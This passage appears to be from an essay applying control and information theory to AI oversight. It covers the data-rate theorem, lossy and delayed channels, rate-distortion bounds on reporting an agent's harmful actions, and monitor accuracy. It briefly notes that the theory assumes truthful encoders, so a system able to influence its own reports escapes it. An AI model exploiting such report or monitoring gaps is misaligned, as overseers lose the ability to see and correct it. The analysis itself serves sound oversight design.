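Baillieul and Antsaklis trace the idea to David Delchamps, who in the early 1990s studied controllers that receive rounded measurements. He showed that an unstable plant needs a minimum rate of feedback, and that near this minimum the controlled plant behaves chaotically. Wong and Brockett treated the limited channel as part of the control problem in *Systems with Finite Communication Bandwidth Constraints—II* (1999). They found an inequality between the channel's data rate and the plant's eigenvalues, with one condition that is necessary for stability and another that is sufficient. These conditions are the same for plants with a single variable. Baillieul obtained some of the other earliest results.

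Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter then proved more general versions for linear plants. Girish Nair and Robin Evans extended the theorem to plants with random disturbances, defining stability as a bounded mean square. Several groups reached the same threshold independently and from different assumptions. Baillieul and Antsaklis take this agreement as a sign that the threshold describes a fundamental relationship rather than a peculiarity of one model.

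### Growth that depends on where the plant is

In a nonlinear plant, the growth factor changes with the state. One of Garcia and colleagues' examples contains the rule that x becomes x³ + x. This rule multiplies small differences by its slope, 3x² + 1. The slope is 1 at x = 0, 4 at x = 1 and 28 at x = 3, so the information needed to keep up rises from 0 to 2 to 4.8 bits per step. A controller that lets the deviation become large therefore needs more information per step to correct it.

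Nair and colleagues proved that the long-run average data rate needed to bring a plant to a chosen point and hold it there depends only on how fast errors grow near that point. They replace the plant with its best linear approximation at the point and apply the usual formula to the eigenvalues of that approximation. Their method first uses a high but finite rate to bring the plant close to the point, then a lower rate to keep it there. The first phase ends after a fixed time, so it doesn't affect the long-run average. However, an overseer whose channel could carry only that average rate might never complete the first phase.

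Often the goal is to keep the plant inside a safe region instead. Researchers have defined two quantities for this case, *topological feedback entropy* and *invariance entropy*, and Kawan and Delvenne report that they are equal for the same discrete-time problem. Invariance entropy is based on the number of different sequences of corrections a controller must have available so that, wherever in the region the plant starts, at least one sequence keeps it inside for τ steps. The entropy is the rate at which the logarithm of this number grows with τ. With n bits, a controller can distinguish at most 2^n states and so select at most 2^n different control inputs (Kawan and Yüksel, 2019, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*).

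Suppose a plant doubles x at every step, and x has to stay between −1 and 1. A single sequence of ten corrections works for at most 1/1,024 of the starting points, so the controller needs at least 1,024 sequences to cover them all. Choosing among them takes at least ten bits, or one bit per step, which agrees with the linear formula.

For linear plants, the same formula covers holding a point, staying in a region and keeping a randomly disturbed plant stable in the long run. Kawan and Yüksel stress that for nonlinear plants these are fundamentally different problems. A randomly disturbed nonlinear plant may move far from any one point, so its behaviour near that point doesn't determine the required rate. In *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels*, Yüksel (2018) proved a lower bound on the rate for a class of such plants.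 The bound averages the logarithm of the volume growth over the states the plant visits, so it depends partly on how well the controller performs. Garcia and colleagues later improved the bound for plants that also have stable directions.

### Not knowing how fast errors grow

The derivation so far assumes that the controller knows a. Suppose instead that the controller knows only that a is between 3.15 and 3.85, and the deviation is exactly 10. Even if it measures this deviation perfectly, it can predict only that the next deviation will be between 31.5 and 38.5 before correction. The best correction is 35, which leaves an error of up to 3.5. Uncertainty about a thus creates new uncertainty about the state, in proportion to the size of the deviation.

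Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, calculated how many more bits this takes. For a plant with one variable, a growth factor of a* ± ε that always exceeds 1, and a fixed set of N messages, the condition is:

N > 2·ln(1 − ε) / ln[(a* − ε)/(a* + ε)]

With a* = 3.5 and ε = 0.35, as above, N has to exceed 4.29, so the encoder needs five messages. If the controller knew a, four would be enough even in the worst case of 3.85. The threshold is 2.10 bits, compared with at most 1.94 when a is known. Applying the ordinary theorem to the fastest plausible growth rate can therefore underestimate the information needed. The best code in this setting also divides the interval unequally, with finer pieces for large deviations, where not knowing a matters most.

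Okano and Ishii's condition also requires ε to be less than 1. In the example, if the growth factor were uncertain by 1.2 either way, a deviation known to be exactly 10 could still grow to 12 after the best possible correction. More bits about the state would not help, because the remaining error comes from uncertainty about the plant.

A similar limit applies when the growth factor changes at random from step to step, and the controller knows how likely each value is but not which one comes next. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) recount in *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* that no controller can keep the mean square of the deviation bounded if the variance of the growth factor exceeds 1, even with a perfect view of the state. They proved that below this limit some finite number of bits per step is enough, provided extreme values are rare enough. A plant that usually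 behaves well but occasionally multiplies errors by a huge factor may therefore be impossible to control at any data rate.

### When the sensor loses the information

The classical theorem puts the bottleneck between an encoder that measures the state perfectly and a controller that receives a shortened message. In practice, the measurement itself may be poor. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves the bottleneck to the sensor, which is fixed and may give noisy and distorted readings of the state.

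Such a sensor has no stated bit rate, so they measure its output by *directed information*. At each step, this is the information the new reading adds about the present state beyond what earlier readings revealed, and the rate is the long-run average per step. Ordinary mutual information would not separate what the readings reveal about the state from the dependence created by the controller's corrections, which also affect the state.

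Li and colleagues proved that the directed information about the unstable part of the state must be at least Σ log₂|μᵢ| bits per step, the same threshold as before. The proof follows the entropy argument above, replacing the R bits of a message with the information in a reading. The bound holds for any relation between state and reading, and random disturbances to the plant don't weaken it.

The data-rate theorem can also rule out a sensor. Suppose each reading is the sum of a signal and normally distributed noise, and that, given the earlier readings, its total variance is never more than three times that of the noise. Each reading then carries at most ½·log₂3, or 0.79 bits, about the state. If errors double between readings, the controller needs at least one bit per reading, so this sensor is inadequate whatever software processes its output. For an overseer, this means checking what the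 logs and alerts record as well as how fast they arrive.

A sensor can supply enough bits in total without supplying the ones the controller needs. For example, a reading might give the size of a deviation to ten decimal places but not its direction, so the controller doesn't know which way to push without first nudging the plant and looking again. Li and colleagues' condition for success therefore adds a term to the threshold that measures how far the remaining uncertainty departs from a bell curve. The term is zero for linear sensors with normally distributed noise. Their proof that this higher rate is enough applies only to plants without random disturbances and requires some regularity in how the uncertainty behaves, so it is narrower than the proof that the original threshold is necessary.

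### What the theorem takes for granted

The lower bound holds for even the best encoder and controller, so no plant that fits the model can be stabilised at a rate below it. The result that a rate above the threshold is enough assumes several favourable conditions. One is that the controller knows how the plant behaves, which the results on uncertain growth relax only in part. Another, which the next section drops, is that the channel delivers every message correctly and on time.

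The theorem also assumes that the encoder reports its observations truthfully, and that the encoder and the controller use the same code and keep the same record of past messages. Suppose a plant doubles x at each step, x starts between −1 and 1, and a single bit gives its sign so that the controller can push by 1 in the opposite direction. If x is 0.5 and the bit is right, the next deviation is 0. If the bit is wrong, the next deviation is 2, and it then grows to 3, 5 and 9 even if every later bit is right, because the controller still pushes by only 1. The check that Kostina and colleagues build into their scheme would catch this mistake, but the same encoder carries out the check. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a plant that can influence its own encoder.

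The controller also needs enough power to correct the plant. If the largest possible correction is U and errors grow by a factor a greater than 1 per step, a deviation x becomes at least a·x − U, which is larger than x whenever x exceeds U/(a − 1). Above that threshold, which equals U when errors double, the deviation keeps growing even if the controller knows the state perfectly. The controller must also be able to correct errors in every direction in which they grow. An overseer who can see an error spreading through a system but has no permission to change that system fails this condition at any data rate.

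Finally, the theorem requires only that the deviation stay within some limit, however wide. If a plant multiplies errors by 1.99 each step, one bit per step meets the requirement, but the uncertainty settles at 200W. With two bits it would settle at about 2W. An overseer who can tolerate an error of at most 10W therefore needs more than the minimum rate. Rate-distortion theory addresses how much more. Nair and colleagues say they don't propose their own scheme as a practical control law, since that would mean considering performance, robustness and complexity too.

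## Noise and delay: when enough capacity is still not enough

The data-rate theorem assumes a channel that delivers every message correctly and on time. Real channels lose and garble messages, and sending data reliably at close to capacity generally requires long blocks of symbols, which the receiver has to wait for. That delay is acceptable when downloading a film, but in a feedback loop the system being controlled keeps changing in the meantime. If errors double at every step, a controller that waits twenty steps for a reliable message faces a deviation about a million times larger than when the wait began.

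Shannon also defined a stricter *zero-error capacity*, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information without any errors. Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, showed that Shannon's ordinary capacity overstates how useful a channel is for control, while zero-error capacity understates it.

### Losing one report in four

Their example uses a channel on which each report gives the deviation exactly but goes missing with probability p. The channel has infinite capacity, because a single report can contain any number of digits. Its zero-error capacity is zero, because any number of reports in a row may go missing. When a report arrives, the controller cancels the deviation, and only the newest disturbance remains. When a report goes missing, the controller does nothing, and the plant multiplies the deviation by a.

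The chance that the last n reports all went missing is pⁿ. By then, a disturbance from the start of the gap has grown by a factor of aⁿ, and its square by a²ⁿ. Gaps of n steps therefore contribute about (p·a²)ⁿ to the mean square of the deviation. If p·a² is 1 or more, these contributions add up without limit, so the mean square stays finite only if:

p·a² < 1

With a = 2, the mean squared deviation stays bounded only if the loss rate is below 25%, however many bits each report contains. At a loss rate of 30%, ten losses in a row have a probability of about six in a million, but they multiply the squared deviation by about a million, so they contribute about 6 to the mean. Twenty in a row contribute about 38, and longer runs contribute even more, so the mean grows without limit. Reports of 1,000 bits would not prevent this, even though they would give the channel a capacity of 700 bits per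 step and the data-rate theorem requires just over one.

The same argument gives different limits for other averages:

| What has to stay finite | Condition | Loss rate if errors double at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size of the deviation | p·a < 1 | below 50% |
| Mean square | p·a² < 1 | below 25% |
| Mean fourth power | p·a⁴ < 1 | below 6.25% |

Higher powers give more weight to large deviations, so whether a channel is good enough depends on how much worse the overseer considers one large error than many small ones. A single capacity figure is therefore not enough to judge a channel.

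These thresholds concern averages, and a system may behave much the same on either side of them. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) argues against treating the threshold for squared error as the point where a system's behaviour changes in kind, because absolute error has a different threshold. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2009) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the uncertainty of an estimate settles into a stable long-run distribution as long as some observations get through. If too many are lost, this distribution has no finite mean. An overseer who loses 30% of reports might therefore do about as well on ordinary days as one who loses 20%, and differ mainly in how bad the rare bad days are.

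The loss rate is usually an estimate. *Learning Control for LQR with Unknown Packet Loss Rate* (2025) proves that a controller designed for an estimated loss rate still works if the true rate is higher by less than a certain margin. Estimating the rate precisely enough can take many observations. If 20 of 100 test reports go missing, the estimate is 20% with a standard error of four percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be above 25%.

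A network can lose commands as well as reports. Schenato, Sinopoli and colleagues (2007), in *Foundations of control and estimation over lossy networks*, found that if the network confirms which commands arrived, there is a critical delivery rate below which even the best controller fails. Without confirmation, the controller doesn't know which of its corrections took effect, so it can't treat estimating the plant's state and choosing a correction as separate tasks. Someone who orders an agent to stop and gets no acknowledgement has a similar problem.

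### Anytime capacity

Sahai and Mitter replace Shannon capacity with a measure that accounts for how quickly messages become reliable. Suppose a sender feeds R new bits into a channel at every step. The receiver guesses every bit sent so far and revises its guesses as more symbols arrive. The code has reliability β if, for some constant K and every delay d, the probability that any bit at least d steps old is still wrong is at most K·2^(−βd). The *anytime capacity* C(β) is the highest rate R at which a code with this reliability exists. It is at least the zero-error capacity and at most the Shannon capacity.

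A controller needs this kind of reliability because the effect of a wrong correction grows by a factor of a at every step until the controller discovers the mistake. The chance of an undiscovered mistake has to shrink fast enough to make up for that growth. To keep the mean of |x|^η finite, where η is 2 for the mean square, the channel must satisfy:

C(η·log₂a) ≥ log₂a

With a = 2 and η = 2, the channel must carry one bit per step, and the chance that an old bit is still wrong must fall by a factor of four each step. When reports can be lost, the chance that none has arrived for d steps is p^d, which falls that fast only if p is at most a quarter. This matches the 25% limit except when p is exactly a quarter. Sahai and Mitter proved that a slightly stricter version of the condition is sufficient if the encoder can observe both the plant and the channel's output.

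They proved that the condition is necessary by turning any successful controller into a communication system:

1. The sender simulates the plant and chooses its disturbances so that they spell out a message, bit by bit.
2. The plant multiplies everything by a at each step, so the older bits move into the higher digits of the accumulated disturbance.
3. A controller that keeps the plant near zero must cancel this sum almost exactly, so the receiver can read the message from the corrections.
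4. The receiver can misread a bit from d steps ago only if the remaining deviation is at least about a^d. If the mean of |x|^η is finite, the probability of such a deviation is at most a constant times a^(−ηd).

A channel that is good enough for stabilising the plant must therefore also be good enough for sending messages with this reliability.

Someone who only watches the plant can manage with a much worse channel than someone who must control it. Suppose another controller already keeps the plant's mean square finite, and a watcher receives perfect reports, half of which go missing. By guessing zero whenever a report is missing, the watcher keeps its mean-square error to at most half the plant's mean square. A controller with the same channel could not keep the mean square finite if errors grew by half at each step, because its mistakes, unlike the watcher's, become part of the plant's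 next deviation. A channel that is good enough for auditing an agent may therefore be inadequate for steering it.

### Rare but very large errors

In the lost-report example, a deviation larger than m requires about log m / log a losses in a row, so its probability falls roughly as m^(−s), where s = log(1/p)/log a. This is a *power law*, under which very large values are much more common than under a bell curve. With 10% loss and a = 2, s is 3.3, so a deviation ten times as large is about 2,100 times rarer. Under a bell curve, a deviation of thirty standard deviations is more than 10^190 times rarer than one of three. The mean square is finite in both cases, so an overseer who watches only this average could miss the difference.

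Sahai and Mitter proved that no encoder and controller can make the probability of a large deviation fall faster than a power law if the channel has a finite set of symbols, no memory and no zero-error capacity. The chance of a long run of bad luck shrinks exponentially with its length, while the deviation grows exponentially during the run. If the channel does have enough zero-error capacity, a controller can keep the deviation within fixed limits. Channels of this type allow no intermediate case.

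Shannon capacity is, however, the right measure for channels that add normally distributed noise to a signal of limited average power, provided the encoder has accurate feedback about what the receiver got. The encoder can send a large deviation as a strong signal, which stands out from the noise, so very large errors become extremely rare.

A small amount of reliable communication can also help. In *Stabilization using both noisy and noiseless feedback*, Sahai adds one error-free bit every k steps to a noisy channel. The controller applies its best guess at the right correction, and the bit indicates whether the guess was correct. If it wasn't, the controller undoes it and tries the next most likely correction. For symmetric channels, this reaches the theoretical upper bound on reliability in the long run, however large k is. Sahai also suggests using the reliable bit to declare an emergency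 when the deviation leaves a wide target range, with an ordinary controller in charge the rest of the time. This is an early version of an alert sent only when needed, and it works only if the alert itself is reliable.

### What happens during the delay

A known, fixed delay doesn't change the thresholds above. Sahai and Mitter proved that if a controller can keep an average of the error finite with fresh messages, it can also do so with messages that are v steps old, although the errors may be a^v times larger. If an overseer can tolerate errors only up to a certain size, that factor may determine whether control is possible.

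If an error has a doubling time T and the first correction takes effect after a delay D, the error grows in the meantime by a factor of:

2^(D/T)

If an error doubles every 10 seconds and a person takes 60 seconds to react, the error will be 64 times as large when they act as when they noticed it. If it doubles every ten minutes, it will grow by only about 7% in that time. The growth depends on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. *To react or not to react* (2014) similarly found, in a model of people balancing a sluggish virtual stick, that a delay much shorter than the stick's time scale affects only the size of its swings.

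A controller can partly make up for delay by predicting. If the last reported deviation was 3 and deviations double every step, it can prepare for 6 after one step or 12 after two. But it can't predict disturbances that arrive after the report was sent. If errors double and each disturbance lies in a range of width W, a perfect report that is v steps old leaves an uncertainty of (2^v − 1)·W. With a delay of one step this is W, the same floor as in the previous section for an unlimited data rate. With a delay of six steps the floor is 63W, and extra capacity can't lower it.

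Above that floor, more capacity can make up for some delay. *The Effect of Time Delay on the Average Data Rate and Performance* (2018) derives a lower bound on the data rate needed for a given quality of control. In its numerical example, the required rate rises with the delay. For constant delays, simple linear codes need at most 1.254 bits per sample more than the bound. Doyle argues in *Universal laws and architectures* that delay matters most in control theory and least in Shannon's theory of communication.

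### When the correction is too weak

The previous section's limit on weak corrections also applies in continuous time. If a deviation x grows at rate α and the strongest possible correction removes U per second, no correction can stop x from growing once it exceeds U/α.

With a delay, an overseer has to react to a smaller deviation. If the deviation grows by a factor of 64 before the correction begins, the overseer must react before the deviation reaches 1/64 of U/α.

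In the first section, a network agent made an error that other machines copied, so the number of faulty machines doubled every minute. Suppose a repair team can fix 100 machines a minute. The growth rate is 0.69 per minute, so the team can catch up if fewer than about 144 machines are faulty when it starts work. If the team takes five minutes to start, the number of faulty machines grows 32-fold, so somebody must raise the alarm when no more than four machines have failed. If it takes ten minutes, a single faulty machine has become 1,024, and repair alone can't catch up. A faster response would help, as would a way to stop the machines from copying the setting, but more detailed reports would not. These figures come from a simple model, and a real fault would spread more slowly as fewer unaffected machines remained.

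Limits on the size of corrections also make the power law more serious, because a single large deviation may then be permanent. Without such limits, a controller can eventually undo even a huge deviation. Sahai and Mitter concluded that stabilizing a system with a hard limit on corrections requires a zero-error capacity of at least log₂a. A channel that can lose any number of reports in a row doesn't meet this requirement. *On the Semi-Decidability of Remote State Estimation and Stabilization* (Boche, Böck and Deppe, 2021) cites a related theorem by Matveev and Savkin, which states that if an unstable plant has a channel with no zero-error capacity, even tiny disturbances will eventually cause arbitrarily large errors.

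"Sooner or later" can mean hours or centuries. Suppose one report is due every second, 10% of reports go missing, and five losses in a row put the plant beyond recovery. This happens on average after 111,110 reports, or about 31 hours. If it takes ten losses in a row, the average wait is about 350 years. If errors double at each step, surviving the five extra losses requires corrections about 32 times as strong. For an overseer, the theorem matters less than whether the expected time to failure is longer than the agent will run.

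### Balancing a stick

Anyone can try out these limits by balancing a stick on a fingertip. The upright stick is unstable because a small tilt makes it fall further, so the balancer has to keep watching for tilt and moving the hand back under the stick. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model the stick as an upright pendulum on a cart. If the stick is light compared with the arm, a small tilt grows at a rate of √(gravity/length). They give 0.3 seconds as a typical delay between seeing and acting.

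| Length | Doubling time | Minimum information rate | Growth in 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.22 s | 4.5 bits per second | 2.6 times |
| 10 cm | 0.07 s | 14 bits per second | 20 times |
| 1 cm | 0.02 s | 45 bits per second | 12,000 times |

These figures are for a stick that has all its weight at the tip and can tilt in only one direction. A uniform stick behaves like a tip-weighted stick two-thirds as long, so for a uniform 1 m stick the values are 5.5 bits per second and 3.2 times. Balancing a stick that can tilt in two directions takes twice the information.

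Shortening the stick from 1 m to 10 cm roughly triples the required information rate, but it raises the growth during the delay from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 20. The required rate is proportional to the growth rate, while the growth during the delay is exponential in it, so reaction time becomes a problem much faster than capacity does as the stick gets shorter.

Leong and Doyle proved that any linear controller in this model amplifies measurement noise at the worst frequency by at least the factor by which a deviation grows during the delay. The limit also depends on where the balancer looks. For a 1 m stick, the minimum amplification is 2.6 if the balancer watches the tip and 15 if they see only the middle. For a stick half as long, watched at the tip, it is only 3.8. Choosing a bad point to watch can therefore do more harm than making the task faster.

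Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, tested the effect of delay on 27 people who balanced a simulated stick with a computer mouse. Their reaction times averaged 227 to 270 milliseconds, depending on the test. The computer added 122 milliseconds, and the experimenters then added up to 300 more in steps of 50. At each delay, the experimenters looked for the shortest stick that a person could balance for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. This length grew roughly with the square of the delay, so doubling the delay required a stick about four times as long.

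In theory, a simple controller that uses only delayed readings of the stick's angle and angular speed can't balance a uniform stick shorter than ¾ × gravity × delay². For a delay of 0.3 seconds, that is 66 cm. At the limiting length, a tilt grows to about 4.1 times its initial size during the delay, whatever the delay is. All 27 people needed sticks longer than this limit. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in judging the stick's motion and in applying the right force.

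The formula doesn't apply to controllers that can predict. *Pole balancing on the fingertip* (Debnath, Chang and colleagues, 2024) models a balancer who accounts for hand movements already under way whose effects aren't visible yet. Practice helps too. *Instability and Information* (2015) reports that novices kept a 56 cm stick up for an average of 14 seconds, and for more than 100 seconds on the third day of practice. Times were far shorter with a 25 cm stick, and every stick eventually fell.

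*Intermittent Feedback-Control Strategy for Stabilizing Inverted Pendulum on Manually Controlled Cart* reports that skilled balancers also make large, sudden movements more often than a bell curve would predict. This resembles Sahai and Mitter's power law but doesn't confirm it, because researchers have explained these movements by random variation in control strength combined with reaction delay, rather than by lost messages.

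In Debnath and colleagues' experiment, arm length limited how far a person could move their hand to correct a falling stick. Two people sat with their backs against a chair and balanced a 57 cm stick for an average of 31 and 25 seconds. In simulations, the stick fell within one or two seconds once the hand reached the end of its range. The researchers also trained a neural network on simulated falls and a small number of real ones. It correctly forecast 60–70% of real falls up to 2.35 seconds ahead, about ten times the balancer's reaction time of 0.23 seconds. Such a warning gives the balancer time to act, but it can prevent a fall only if the hand still has room to move.

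## Rate-distortion theory: how much must be reported about each action

The data-rate theorem concerns keeping errors within some limit, however wide. But an overseer usually has a particular tolerance and wants to know how detailed the reports must be to keep errors within it. *Rate-distortion theory*, the part of Shannon's information theory that covers incomplete descriptions, answers this question. Engineers use it to design compression for speech, images and video.

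Suppose an agent takes an action X and the overseer receives a report X̂ about it. A *distortion measure* d(x, x̂) gives the cost of receiving the report x̂ when the truth is x. The *rate-distortion function* R(D) is the lowest rate, in bits per action, at which the average cost can stay at or below D. For actions that are independent of one another:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all ways of reporting that keep the average of d(X, X̂) at or below D

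*Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina, 2026) describes the minimum rate as a limit for long blocks, because a code can generally approach it only by encoding many actions together.

For example, if half of an agent's actions are harmful and the overseer accepts a wrong label on one action in ten, the rate falls from one bit per action to 1 − h₂(0.1), or 0.53 bits, where h₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event.

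A version of the capacity claim now follows as a theorem. If an agent takes λ independent actions per second and the reports have an average distortion of at most D, then by definition they carry at least λR(D) bits per second about the actions. No channel delivers more information than its capacity, so C ≥ λR(D). The first section's inequality, C > λb, did not specify b, the number of bits the overseer needs per action. Here b is R(D), which depends on how the agent behaves, which errors count and how many of them the overseer accepts.

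### Which errors count

The distortion measure gives "consequential" a precise meaning: if confusing two actions costs nothing, a report doesn't have to distinguish them.

In the earlier example, the agent has 1,000 equally likely sequences of actions, ten of which send customer records outside the company. Identifying the sequence takes about 10 bits, while reporting only whether records left takes 0.081 bits. A perfect report of whether records left and, if so, which of the ten sequences sent them takes 0.114 bits. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases, and they differ only in which reporting errors matter.

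The distortion measure must also penalize worse errors more heavily. If one action in a thousand is harmful and every wrong label carries the same penalty, a report that always reads "harmless" is right 99.9% of the time, so an overseer can meet a 99.9% accuracy target without learning anything. If missing a harmful action carries 100 times the penalty of a false alarm, which we set to 1, the same report has an average penalty of 0.1, and any tolerance below that requires information. In general, R(D) is zero when the best fixed report has an average penalty of D or less, just as the best blind control lowered the information requirement in Touchette and Lloyd's inequality.

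*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (Guo and Guo, 2026) applies this idea to access logs. The reader must decide whether a given service may currently write to a given database, and the distortion is the probability of a wrong decision. The log records grants, withdrawals, reinstatements, expiry dates, group memberships and maintenance windows. With six services, four databases and four groups, every answer depends on at most 72 facts, such as the latest valid decision about one service and one database. Keeping the log line that last set each fact is enough to answer every question correctly, even if the log has a million lines.

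Selecting lines by relevance to the question can fail badly if the method ignores the order of events. In Guo and Guo's test case, a permission changes m times, alternating between granted and withdrawn, and the method keeps b lines. The reader must tell apart two histories that differ only in the order of the last two changes. Guo and Guo proved that any reader's error rate is at least ½ − b/(m − 1). With 41 changes and ten lines kept, at least a quarter of the answers are wrong. The selected lines may all be relevant and accurate, but they often omit the ones that show which change came last.

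Their experiments with language models as readers show how much the choice of report can matter. Given the full log, a model with 14 billion parameters decided correctly 83% of the time after eight events, but only 48% of the time after 256, no better than guessing. Given only the current facts, the same model ranked permitted requests above forbidden ones almost perfectly at every length. After 1,024 events, a much larger reasoning model was still right 87% of the time from the full log, compared with 99% from the facts, which took about a twentieth as much text. The length at which a log becomes unmanageable therefore depends on the reader, and these experiments did not test human readers.

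### The price of accuracy in a control loop

Rate-distortion theory also extends the data-rate theorem from keeping errors bounded to keeping them small. Take the plant from that section, which multiplies its deviation by a at each step, and let the disturbances follow a bell curve with variance σ². Suppose that after each report the controller's estimate of the deviation has a mean-square error of D. By the next step, the plant has multiplied this error by a and added a new disturbance, so the controller's uncertainty has a variance of a²D + σ². The next report has to bring it back down to D. Describing a bell-curve quantity of variance V to within a mean-square error of D takes ½·log₂(V/D) bits, so the rate is:

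R = ½·log₂(a² + σ²/D)

Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, give an equivalent formula in terms of how far the plant strays from its target. If corrections are free and unlimited, the controller cancels the deviation it has estimated, and the plant's next deviation has a mean square of a²D + σ². The following table uses σ² = 1 and adds a stable plant for comparison:

| Allowed error D | Bits per step, a = 2 | Mean-square deviation, a = 2 | Bits per step, a = 0.5 |
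|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.002 | 401 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 1.4 | 1.68 |
| 0.01 | 3.35 | 1.04 | 3.32 |

As D grows, the rate for the unstable plant falls towards log₂|a|, the minimum of one bit per step set by the data-rate theorem. Near that minimum, cutting the rate slightly, from 1.16 to 1.002 bits, raises the mean-square deviation from 5 to 401. At higher rates, increasing the rate from 1.90 to 3.35 bits lowers the deviation only from 1.4 to 1.04, because no report can remove the newest disturbance.

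An overseer who only wants the stable plant's error to stay bounded needs no reports. But if D is 0.01, the overseer needs almost as many bits for the stable plant as for the plant whose errors double. The amount of information needed therefore depends on the growth rate when the tolerance is loose, and on the size of the disturbances relative to the tolerance when it is tight. An overseer who must keep every mistake small can need detailed reports even about an agent whose mistakes never spread.

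Kostina and Hassibi proved that, for this kind of plant, a channel cannot achieve a given level of control if its capacity is below the value the formula gives for that level. They also describe a simple code that sends only the *innovation*, the difference between the true state and what the controller had predicted. In their numerical example, this code stayed within about 0.7 bits per step of the lower bound. The analogous report to an overseer would leave out whatever the overseer could have predicted, which works only if the writer of the report knows what the overseer expects.

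The formula assumes that every report arrives before the next step. Reports that can arrive later can be shorter, because the encoder can describe several steps together. For small D, *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) gives a rate of ½·log₂(σ²/D) for delayed reports. With a = 2, this is 1.66 bits per step at D = 0.1, compared with 1.90 for immediate reports. At D = 0.01, the difference shrinks to 0.03 bits.

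Sahai and Mitter proved in *Source coding and channel requirements for unstable processes* that these delayed descriptions contain two kinds of information. One stream of log₂|a| bits per step records what the receiver needs from the past to follow the future. The effect of a mistake in this stream grows with the plant's state, so the stream needs the anytime reliability described in the previous section. The remaining bits describe details of the past that no longer affect the future, so ordinary reliability is enough for them. With a = 2 and D = 0.1, one bit per step needs anytime reliability and the remaining 0.66 bits need only ordinary reliability. By analogy, an agent's overseer might want a short, very reliable stream about errors that are still spreading, and a less reliable log for everything else.

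Atay and colleagues extended part of this theory to nonlinear plants and to any measure of cost. They define F as the smallest directed information from the plant's states to the controller's actions that achieves a given average cost. Over a long run, the number of bits the controller needs per step lies between F and F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2. If F is 100, this range is 100 to about 109 bits. If F is 1, it is 1 to about 5.1 bits, which is much wider relative to F, so the result is less informative for plants that need little information per step. The result also proves only that a suitable code exists and doesn't provide a practical one.

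### One harmful action in a thousand

If an agent takes 1,000 independent actions a second, and one in 1,000 is harmful on average, a report that marks exactly the harmful ones must carry h₂(0.001) ≈ 0.0114 bits per action, or about 11.4 bits per second.

The overseer may accept some false alarms as long as the report misses nothing. To express this as a distortion measure, we can give a missed harmful action an infinite cost and every flag a cost of 1, so that D is the share of actions the report flags. With p as the share of harmful actions, the function is:

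R(D) = h₂(p) − D·h₂(p/D), for D between p and 1

If the report may flag 1% of actions, the rate falls to about 0.0067 bits per action.

| Share of actions flagged | Flags per second | Harmful share of flags | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | all | 11.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 in 10 | 6.7 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |

A shorter report can create more work than a longer one. With 1% of actions flagged, the report leaves 4.7 bits per second of uncertainty about which flagged actions are harmful. Someone has to resolve that uncertainty by inspecting ten actions a second instead of one, and each inspection may require reading thousands of bits of evidence.

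Accepting misses saves fewer bits. A report that never raises a false alarm but misses one harmful action in ten at random still needs 9.9 bits per second. Most of the 11.4 bits are used to locate the rare harmful actions, and this report must still locate 90% of them.

For this share of harmful actions, the requirement is highest when actions are independent. Suppose the harmful actions instead come in runs of exactly 100, with one run per 100,000 actions on average. The share is still one in 1,000, but the report only has to indicate where each run starts, which takes about 0.2 bits per second. An agent that repeats the same mistake is therefore easier to report on than one that makes the same number of unrelated mistakes, although the repeated mistake may do more harm before anyone stops it.

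### What a short report takes for granted

As with the card payments in the first section, the figure of 11.4 bits per second holds only if the writer of the report already knows which actions are harmful. If judging an action takes 1,000 bits of evidence, the writer must take in a million bits per second to produce those 11.4 bits. A later section on delegation covers who can do this.

A less accurate monitor produces a longer report with less information about which actions are harmful. Suppose a monitor labels harmful and harmless actions correctly 99% of the time. It flags about 11 actions a second, ten of them wrongly. Reporting its labels exactly takes 87 bits per second, nearly eight times what a perfect monitor's labels would take. Yet these labels carry only 6.4 bits per second about which actions are harmful, because most of the report describes the monitor's mistakes.

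The writer must also decide what to keep before anyone knows what the overseer will ask. Guo and Guo had a language model maintain a running summary of current permissions, rewriting it every 16 events. After 256 events, its answers were no better than chance. The final summaries used 171 of the 256 available tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), but mentioned the permission in question in only 8 of 80 cases. The model had dropped entries that seemed inactive and could not recover them when they became relevant again. Its errors came mainly from choosing what to keep, since it interpreted 35,743 of 35,744 log lines correctly when it saw them one at a time. Its accuracy rose to 80% when it interpreted each line and a fixed rule updated the record.

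Approaching the minimum rate requires grouping actions into one report, which delays the report. A code that reports each action separately, using at least one bit each, needs at least 1,000 bits per second, nearly ninety times the minimum. One report per second, covering 1,000 actions, needs between 11.4 and 12.4 bits on average, because a suitable code needs at most one bit per message more than the entropy, a standard result that Kostina and Hassibi recall. But the overseer may then learn of a harmful action a second late, after the agent has taken another 1,000 actions. Reporting every hundredth of a second shortens the delay but requires 100 bits per second even at one bit per report.

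A channel that carries exactly 11.4 bits per second would also fall behind whenever several harmful actions came close together. About one second in 270 contains five or more harmful actions. Identifying five actions among 1,000 takes 43 bits, or nearly four seconds at that rate. Reports would be delayed longest when the most is going wrong, so a channel for urgent reports needs spare capacity.

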